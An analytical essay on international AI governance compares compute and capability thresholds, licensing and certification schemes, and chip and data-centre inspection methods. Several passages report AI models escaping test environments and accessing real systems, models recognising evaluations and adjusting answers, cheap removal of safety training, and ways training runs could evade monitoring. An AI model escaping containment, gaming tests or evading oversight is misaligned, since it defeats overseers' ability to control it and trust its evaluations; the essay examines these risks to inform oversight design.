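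The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The developer can contest the presumption. European Commission guidelines also treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so compute thresholds can differ by type of model.

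According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), these rules all depend on figures that developers report themselves. Even when developers report honestly, the figures become less informative as algorithms improve.

### How a compute threshold loses its value

The most useful estimate of this effect comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. (Anson Ho led this study, and Lewis Ho led the one on institutions.) They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of capability. They then modelled capability as

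C = k log F + b

where C is the model's capability and F is its training compute. The constant k reflects how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. As b rises, a developer needs less compute to reach the same C. From three families of Meta's Llama models, the researchers estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

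Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today, and a treaty sets its threshold there. At this rate, a developer could reach the same capability with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The two-year figure is also well below the EU's lower threshold.

The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an earlier estimate of a factor of three per year, while the newer study gives a range from one (no improvement) to 50.

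| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 50 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

The figure of 50 comes from the Llama 3.1 family, whose results the researchers trusted less. They also assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which may be wrong. They left out distilled models, which learn partly from the output of a larger model and can take even less computing power to train. The factor of six is therefore a rough central estimate. But even at a factor of three a year, a fixed threshold would be badly out of date before most treaties came into force.

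Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar increases by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain from better algorithms, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability almost eightfold each year, so more developers could afford it.

Data on how Anthropic's models had improved, published in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), support the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A post on the forum LessWrong called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A reply pointed out that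 Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the figure applied only to "most" models. A threshold of 10²⁶ may therefore have covered the company's best models, but it would have missed others that advanced the frontier when they came out.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. That claim flatters the company, but Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting rules that would probably cover more of its own models.

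Other experts want to raise the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶, because the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. Belfield also expected thresholds to rise, so that they would cover only a few systems. The disagreement is about the regulator's mandate. A regulator meant to cover the leading developers should raise its threshold as they use more compute, but one meant to cover systems above a fixed level of danger should lower it as algorithms improve.

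### What a capability threshold needs

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it is based on what a model can do. Altman preferred this approach in 2023 but did not say how it would work. A regulator would have to name a dangerous ability, choose a test for it, decide what result is too high, and get enough access to the model to run the test properly.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices try to carry out a simulated version of the main steps in an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the evaluators compare their success rates. If 10 out of 100 people succeeded alone and 15 out of 100 succeeded with the model, the difference could easily be due to chance, given the size of the groups. If a larger trial confirmed the increase, somebody would still have to decide whether it was acceptable, which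 is as much a political judgement as a scientific one.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, and the test can no longer distinguish between the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research were also getting harder to measure. The funder Open Philanthropy had earlier warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role policymakers expected them to play.

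A combined scale like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would help, because evaluators can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy. In simulations, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, so it is better suited to starting an investigation than to triggering a penalty. A single score can also hide the ability that matters to a regulator. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks would care mainly about the coding.

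Kaplan discussed another candidate, pretraining loss, which is closely related to the perplexity measure that OpenAI had proposed. Developers already track loss, but it reflects only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that follows. A limit based on loss alone would therefore ignore much of the training that turns a text predictor into a capable agent.

The two kinds of threshold work best together. A low compute threshold could determine which developers must notify the body and submit to tests, and the test results could determine what further duties apply. Developers would know before training whether they had to notify the body, and the body would not have to treat every large model as dangerous. Models below the compute threshold would still need to come under the body's oversight in some other way, such as through an incident report or a strong result on public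 benchmarks.

Someone would also have to keep the thresholds up to date. Ansari notes that the EU's law allows changes to its figure but contains no formula for making them. An international body would be slower still if every change needed a treaty amendment. The treaty could instead describe the dangers in general terms and put the numbers and tests in an annex, which a governing board could revise each year on the advice of technical experts. Governments may resist this because rules they accepted for two of their companies could later apply to twenty. The experts who know most about new capabilities often work for the developers, so the board would also need advice from the national safety institutes and independent evaluators.

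### What different mandates would have covered

The Hugging Face breach is the best test case so far. A mandate limited to released models would not have covered it. By McCandlish's account, neither would one limited to models above 10²⁶ operations. A mandate based on hacking ability would have covered it if it included internal testing. Inspectors might not have prevented the attack, but a duty to report escapes from test environments could have alerted an outside body almost two months before OpenAI publicly confirmed its role, since the company had seen such escapes in late May.

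DeepSeek's R1 would have fallen below a training-compute threshold of either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese company released this open-weight reasoning model in January 2025 and claimed that it rivalled leading closed systems at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and R1's extra training added comparatively little. A capability threshold might have covered R1, but only if the body had tested the model before its release, since nobody could recall the weights afterwards.

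The best argument for a wide mandate is that people can modify open models after release. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own service, so closed models are also vulnerable. No threshold based on the size of a training run would cover such a change. A mandate over all AI would formally cover it, but Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025, far more than any inspectorate could examine. A regulator limited to frontier models could still require developers to test, before release, how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards.

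## Standards, licences and certification

An international body could directly license the developers of the models its mandate covers. It could instead certify governments, which would license developers on their own territory, or write technical standards and let each state decide whether to adopt them. Direct licensing would require states to give up the most authority, and shared standards the least.

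### Direct licensing

Two American plans together cover most steps in direct licensing, from the application to the loss of a licence, though both are proposals for national law.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had convened the hearing, announced the first plan on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Under the plan, as summarised by Blumenthal's office, companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would keep a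 public database of models and serious failures.

The Hawley-Blumenthal framework uses both "register" and "licensing", much as Altman's written testimony did. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, read it as requiring companies to apply for and receive a licence. That is probably right, since the audit power applies to companies "seeking licenses". But the framework does not specify what test result would justify a refusal, how long a decision could take, or how a company would lose its licence. Its conditions also concern how a company works, not what its models can do, so a company could have all four programmes and still build a dangerous model.

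Anthropic's plan of June 2026 has more to say about tests and penalties. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and modelled the government's power to block or reverse a release on agencies like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework*, by Anthropic (2026), sets out the procedure:

1. The rules cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.
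2. The developer tests its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It publishes the results, along with a general risk report every six months.
3. An independent evaluator sees the unredacted report, gets access to the developer's most capable models and publishes its own review.
4. A government agency looks for specific violations. These are missing documents, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, and a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.
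5. The agency can seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the problem. In extreme cases, it can seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic's framework is less like aviation regulation than Amodei's comparison suggests. The FAA must approve an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it, but under Anthropic's framework a developer does not apply for approval and may release a model unless the agency intervenes. The framework also does not clearly require the outside evaluator to finish before each release, because the evaluator reviews the six-monthly report. Anthropic has therefore proposed a power to stop releases, which is weaker than licensing but much stronger than anything in OpenAI's plans for the same year.

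Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to limit this power. They could require the agency to win a lawsuit before imposing a penalty, with temporary orders available in an emergency. They could also allow it to act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. That restriction would protect companies from political favouritism, but it would leave the agency unable to act if its staff noticed a danger that the evaluator had missed.

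The worry about arbitrary power is reasonable. In June 2026 the White House ordered a framework for "voluntary" federal oversight. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) described the same administration as "fumbling toward" increasingly drastic ways of controlling the industry, and Anthropic in particular. A government without a licensing law can still stop a model, as the Commerce Department did that June, but the company has no list of grounds to check the decision against. A good licensing law would set out those grounds, which would restrain the regulator as well as the developer.

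Each of these steps would be harder for an international body. Members would have to let it decide whether a company on their territory could sell a product, and they would have to agree on which court would hear the company's appeal. Companies would also worry more about trade secrets if the testers were foreign.

### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, a scheme meant to avoid these problems by having an International AI Organization (IAIO) deal with governments.

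The IAIO first agrees on minimum standards with national regulators. Each state writes them into its own law and issues three kinds of licence. The first is for developing and deploying a frontier model, with an example threshold of 10²⁴ operations, the second is for any company that trains models above a certain amount of compute, and the third is for large data centres, perhaps those with more than 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre may not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer, so a company that ignored the rules would struggle to find somewhere to train.

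The IAIO then audits the state to check that the laws exist and that the regulator can enforce them. If the state passes, other certified states trade with it freely. If it fails, they refuse to import products that contain or depend on its AI, and may also stop selling it advanced chips.

The scheme could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually hesitate to punish a violation because each would rather another bore the cost. Under this version, every member would already have the restrictions in its law, so a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change that law. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would take more political will to launch and could unravel if a major market left.

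A small state that cannot afford its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while the state's courts imposed any penalties.

The main advantage over direct licensing is secrecy. American officials would examine American laboratories and Chinese officials Chinese ones, and the IAIO would see only how well each regulator did its job. This also makes the audit weaker, because a government could pass good laws, hire qualified staff and quietly enforce the rules leniently against its leading company, and auditors who never saw the model might not notice. Secrecy also makes standards harder to set. Trager and colleagues point out that setting a compute threshold well may require knowing about the latest algorithms, which the leading states would not want to share. They suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it, although they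 expect such advice to be less persuasive, and rival governments would have good reason to suspect a threshold that favoured the country proposing it.

### What happened to Thailand

Civil aviation is the closest precedent. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but it does not license airlines or ground planes. National regulators such as the FAA use its standards to decide which countries' airlines may fly to their airports.

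Thailand shows how much a bad rating can hurt. An ICAO audit found 33 significant safety concerns, according to a timeline by the Thai regulator, CAAT (2017). ICAO informed other governments in March 2015. The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015) reported that Japan blocked new flights from Thailand but let existing ones continue, and that Thai AirAsia X, NokScoot and Asia Atlantic Airlines had to cancel services. On 18 June ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website.

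The Thai government set up a command centre to deal with the problem, brought in experts from a subsidiary of Britain's aviation regulator and, from September 2016, began recertifying its international airlines. ICAO lifted the red flag in October 2017, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017).

The pressure worked without any treaty power to punish Thailand, but it took more than two years and fell on companies that may have done nothing wrong. Thai Airways insisted that its operations met international standards. ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand* reports that the airline still had to undergo extra audits by foreign authorities because they could not rely on Thailand's. This is unfair to a careful company, although it also gives that company a strong reason to demand a better regulator at home.

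### The money-laundering list

The other main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up to fight money laundering. It assesses whether countries have suitable laws and whether those laws work in practice, and it places countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" or "black" list. Grey-listing is a public warning that banks and investors respond to.

Kida and Paetzold (2021) used machine learning to estimate the size of this response in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, written for the International Monetary Fund. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* gives their result as an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller fall in banking and capital inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Either fall would worry a finance minister,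 though the effect is hard to isolate because firms may pull back while the FATF is still evaluating a country, before any listing.

Countries do respond to the FATF. Trager and colleagues cite a rise in compliance with its recommendations from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They also acknowledge that money laundering is hard to measure, so better laws may not have reduced it by much. An AI body could have the same problem if it counted statutes and inspectors but could not tell whether models had become safer.

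Both precedents depend on a bottleneck. An airline has to land at another country's airport, and an international payment usually has to pass through another country's bank. AI imports are harder to block, because customers can reach a model over the internet and customs officers cannot tell by looking at a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Chips are a better bottleneck because they have few suppliers, so the export half of the scheme looks more practical than the import half.

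Import bans might also face a challenge at the WTO. A panel would consider how important the aim was, how much the ban contributed to it, how much it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that restrictions in line with agreed international standards would probably pass if they reduced the risks. That seems plausible for a ban on a dangerous model. A ban on every product that the model had helped to design would be harder to defend, since banning the model alone would be an obvious milder measure.

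### Shared standards without a veto

In the third arrangement, the international body sets standards for testing models and reporting the results but does not license their release. States can write the standards into law, use them as guidance or ignore them. OpenAI proposed an arrangement of this kind in September 2026.

Such standards can still be useful. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which the company helped start. Appia would turn international standards into practical criteria, and outside assessors would use them to check models. National institutions could then accept each other's evidence, so a developer would not have to repeat nearly the same test in ten countries. Regulators could also compare the results.

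Some voluntary standards succeed because customers will pay more for certified products. Trager and colleagues give the example of the Forest Stewardship Council, whose label can raise the price of wood because buyers want to know that it came from a well-managed forest. AI buyers have less reason to pay extra for protection against catastrophe, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers.

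OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for US federal law would require CAISI evaluations, which makes it stricter than a voluntary standard, but it would not give CAISI a veto. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

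Fatima Faisal Khan examined the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology. She concluded that the evaluation, though nominally mandatory, would be closer to advice. It would work like a well-funded government team that attacks a model to find its weaknesses but leaves the company to decide what to do about them. Companies would still face bad publicity and the threat of liability, which Khan thought would be enough for most purposes but not for the worst risks, because a court cannot undo a catastrophe.

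The deadline makes this worse. CAISI would be most likely to miss it when several companies were releasing powerful models at once, which is when its work would matter most. As Khan put it, "the consequence of the regulator being too busy is that the model ships." She suggested a limited extension instead, a small change that would remove the developer's incentive to submit a model when the office was busy. OpenAI's design does avoid giving one government office control over what companies may publish, which Khan recognised as a legitimate aim.

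She also warned against Congress overriding state laws on the same risks, as the blueprint proposes, before there are agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement. None exist yet, so if Congress acted now, working laws such as California's would disappear with nothing usable to replace them. A country that gave up its own rules for unfinished international standards would be taking the same risk.

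### A company outside the scheme

Suppose a company in a non-member country trains a frontier model there and sells online access to banks in member states. Tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer systems and that its safeguards are easy to remove.

With direct licensing, the body would have no authority in the company's home country, but members could forbid their banks to use unlicensed models. The company would have to apply for a licence to keep those customers. The body would test the model and refuse the licence, and the banks would have to stop using it. The company could then improve its safeguards and apply again, whether or not its government joined. In the meantime, it could keep training models, using them internally and selling them in other countries outside the scheme.

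With certification, the test result would make no difference. The banks could not buy even a perfectly safe model from the company, because its government had no certificate. The company could lobby its government to join, or move to a certified country. Members could also refuse to sell chips to its home country, which would make the next model harder to train. Direct licensing would make training harder only if members added chip controls to it.

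With shared standards, the outcome for customers would depend on what each member had adopted. If a member had made the standards binding and given its regulator a veto, its banks would lose access. If it had copied OpenAI's blueprint, the company would publish the bad result but could keep selling. If it had adopted nothing, its banks might never hear about the test.

Certification puts the most pressure on the company's government, but direct licensing treats the company more fairly. A combined scheme could let a company from an uncertified country qualify if it accepted direct monitoring by the international body. But the company's government would have less reason to join, and might not let the monitors in.

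Standards, licences and certification would do little if the company published the model's weights. Members could order websites to remove the weights, but the banks' attackers would already have copies.

### Whether licences protect the largest companies

Critics objected to licensing as soon as Altman proposed it. AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) reported that Alex Ratner, chief executive of the AI company Snorkel AI, called the idea "self-serving, designed to reserve AI for a chosen few like OpenAI". He thought early regulation would lock in the lead of companies that could already afford large models, and would harm the academic and open-source work the industry had depended on. Tim Sweeney of Epic Games compared requiring a licence to write code with requiring one to write words. Three years later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should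 block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to secure its own dominance.

The usual reply is that small developers would be exempt. Under Anthropic's plan, a start-up could train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and stay outside the rules until it earned or spent enough. Sweeney's comparison is weak against such a rule because ordinary programmers would not be affected. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an outside evaluation, so it would probably mind the delay more than the fee.

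The threshold of 10²⁴ operations that Trager and colleagues gave as an example would have covered DeepSeek's V3, but Anthropic's threshold would not have. Exemptions are risky because a small company can build a dangerous model, and this becomes easier every year as algorithms improve. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be necessary, but it would give small developers less protection.

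An exemption also does not help a company that is about to outgrow it. Khan described the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint as a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the leaders. Public funding for a company's first evaluation would lower that barrier.

OpenAI itself turned against licences, which counts against the simplest version of the objection, that licensing is mainly a way to keep out competitors. If it were, the company would have had good reason to keep asking for it. But incumbents can gain from regulation in other ways. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its measurements with the frontier developers, using data they supplied. Khan considered influence over those measurements more lasting than influence over the law, because whoever defines the test largely decides what counts as dangerous. This is a reason to keep companies from controlling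 the tests, but not to drop licensing, because a scheme without licences is just as open to the same problem.

The objection has more force for open models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, report incidents and cut off access if it loses its licence, but a developer that has published its model's weights cannot reliably do any of these. It therefore could not meet most licence conditions after release, and the regulator would have to make its whole decision beforehand. This is a heavier burden, but it follows from the developer's reduced control over the model once the weights are public.

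Gomes argues that restricting open models may also push people towards unsupervised channels. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors needed for AI, so for much of the world a downloaded model is one of the few ways to build independent systems. As evidence that people evade restrictions, Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence is only partly relevant, because the smuggling case concerns chips and the employees were using public services that their employers had banned. It still suggests that a licensing scheme would work better if it gave poorer countries an affordable, supervised way to use good models.

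## Inspection and monitoring

An international body would rely mostly on facts supplied by developers when it granted licences or judged compliance with standards, so it would need its own ways to check those facts. Its inspectors could track chips from the factory, look for data centres, examine reports of training runs, test finished models and interview staff. Physical evidence is the easiest to verify but the least useful for judging whether a model is dangerous.

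### Chips and sales records

Only a few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concluded that inspectors could therefore track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre.

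*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a global registry of chips. Inspectors could ask an owner to produce a registered chip, or check its location remotely. Servers in known places would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of these servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

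Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. An inspectorate with access to sales records could locate more. Koopmanschap and Barten expected investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

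A record of chip ownership shows who has the means to train a large model but not whether they have done so, because the same chips can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or run a climate simulation.

### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose that a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run takes

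10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer with 100,000 chips could finish in 29 days, but would need more than nine months with 10,000 and almost eight years with 1,000.

The 29-day version, with 100,000 H100s, would be easy to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power use of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts. A site of that size needs a large grid connection and a conspicuous cooling plant, and there would be building permits and company documents for it. Most data centres above about 10 megawatts can be found in satellite images without the host country's help. Smaller ones look like ordinary buildings because they use much the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. The 10-megawatt detection threshold comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

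Locating a data center would not show inspectors what it was being used for. A steady load of 100 megawatts could come from a training run or from serving millions of customers. Ansari found no published study of the false alarm rate for power monitoring, which a treaty body would need to know before it accused anyone.

A chip registry would also have to be very accurate, because the run in this example needs only 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips for a month. A million missing chips could complete it in three days, although anyone running them in one place would need about a gigawatt of power and would be easy to find.

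Better algorithms make the inspectors' task harder. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, which was the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the same 29-day run shrinks as follows:

| | Operations | Chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 17,000 | 17 MW |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 | 3 MW |

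Within two years, a site capable of the training run would be too small for satellites to find reliably. The rate of improvement is very uncertain, and the leading developers would probably keep building sites that anyone can see. But a regulator that wanted to cover every system above a fixed level of danger could not rely on satellites for long.

The example may already make the inspectors' task look easier than it is. Anthropic trained many of its 2026 models with considerably less than 10²⁶ operations, and backslashN noted that the company's figure included reinforcement learning. In the same post, backslashN pointed out that this is a problem for Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously.

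Spreading a training run across several sites has a similar effect, since each site is smaller and the records may belong to different companies in different countries. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can train frontier models.

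Chip tracking would help with both problems. If inspectors recorded every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joined. The unrecorded chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete, so good factory records would probably help a treaty more than better satellites would.

### Reports of training runs

Developers would have to report large training runs, and inspectors could compare the reports with a data centre's own records. At the rate in the example, a reported run of 10²⁵ operations should have taken about 290,000 chip-days. If the billing records showed 2.9 million, inspectors would have good reason to ask why, and the developer would have to explain the difference. The cause could be innocent, such as failed runs or idle chips.

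Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. Thirteen of them are for monitoring or verification, and the main ones are:

| Method | What it could show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres and chip factories | Which chips are there | Ready now |
| Cloud companies' records | How many chip-hours a customer used | Ready now |
| Power monitoring | That a large computing site is running | Ready now, for rough checks |
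| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are probably training a model | Ready now, if the operator cooperates |
| Chip registry and remote location checks | Who owns a chip and roughly where it is | Near term |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Whether the reported run produced the model | Needs research |
| Secure areas inside chips | What a chip computed, without revealing the data | Needs research |
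| Joint cryptographic approval | That several governments agreed to a run | Speculative |

Under proof of training, a developer would save copies of the model's weights during the training run and record the data used between copies. An inspector would then pick a stretch of the run, repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. The inspector could do this on a computer that both sides trust, to protect trade secrets. The method would confirm that a reported run took place, but could not show that the developer had reported every run. Researchers have not yet made the method secure enough to rely on.

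Software that classifies workloads is further along. In one set of tests, it used signals such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, or 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs. Nobody has tested it systematically against an uncooperative operator. It could help inspectors decide where to look, but its results would be poor evidence of a violation.

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Chip meters might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, they would be ready between about 2032 and 2034. This delay is a serious problem for a treaty that depends on meters. However, Ansari also considers site visits and power monitoring well suited to a treaty, and both are possible now. Ansari's ratings of these methods are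 one researcher's reading of the public literature, not a survey of engineers.

Ansari argues that hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find later. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

Until better hardware exists, inspectors would have to watch data centres more closely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would let its technical body limit how fast chips exchange data, so that inspectors could distinguish permitted use of existing models from prohibited training. Monitoring would also use measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The commentary cites the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent.

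An agreement to slow AI development would need different records, because a developer could stay under every compute threshold and still move chips from serving customers to research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its workloads in chip-hours, with details such as the model and the type of work, and publish the totals. In their illustration, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%.

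Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic version of their scheme robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had a strong incentive to mislead. An error of that size could hide a small cut, but not one as large as the cut in their illustration. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research, because they could not determine this from the number of chip-hours.

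### Why a model is harder to judge than uranium

A nuclear inspector does not need to be able to build a bomb to measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that AI inspection lacks this advantage, because testers may have to understand abilities that exceed their own.

Rost compared six arrangements, including the IAEA and Britain's AI Security Institute, on six dimensions from political theory:

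- **Legitimacy:** whether the people bound by decisions could accept the reasons for them.
- **Accountability:** whether an independent body can see what happens, demand an explanation and impose consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** whether anyone outside can correct or stop the system.
- **Non-domination:** whether the people affected can contest decisions.
- **Subsidiarity:** whether authority sits at the lowest level that can use it well.
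- **Resilience:** whether the arrangement can survive the failure of one part.

The IAEA was rated "strong" on accountability, largely because its inspectors measure physical quantities. The British institute was rated "adequate" on accountability but "failing" on corrigibility, because it tests models only with the developers' permission and cannot stop a release. AI companies' voluntary commitments failed on four of the six criteria.

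These ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that the sample cannot show whether oversight of frontier AI is weak because the models are so capable or because governments have given the overseers so little power. The British institute's low score on corrigibility mostly supports the second explanation, and a law could fix it.

Rost's argument about testing is stronger. A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended test system, the inspector needs no special skill to see that it succeeded. If it fails, the model may be incapable, or the tester may have given it poor tools, too few attempts or bad instructions. Rost also cites research in which frontier models recognised tests with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers. Inspectors therefore need the most skill to conclude that a model is safe, which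 licensing decisions often require.

Inspectors would need a great deal of computing power. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, which dated from January. The company found it in August, after assembling transcripts to share with METR.

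Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and the company used Claude to review them. Human inspectors could not read that many, so an inspectorate would need its own AI system to do the same work. If it borrowed the developer's model, it would be relying on the kind of system it was meant to check. The case also shows the value of outside review, since the company had full access to its own records and still missed an incident until it had to prepare them for someone else.

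Inspectors would also have to know that an unreleased model existed before they could ask to test it. Data that Anthropic published in December 2026 included three internal models, from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that the November model scored well above the company's best public model.

### What METR could establish

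METR's work at Anthropic is the closest existing example of an outside inspection of a frontier developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supported its assessment with a chain of claims, including that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model acted against its developers' intentions.

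In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

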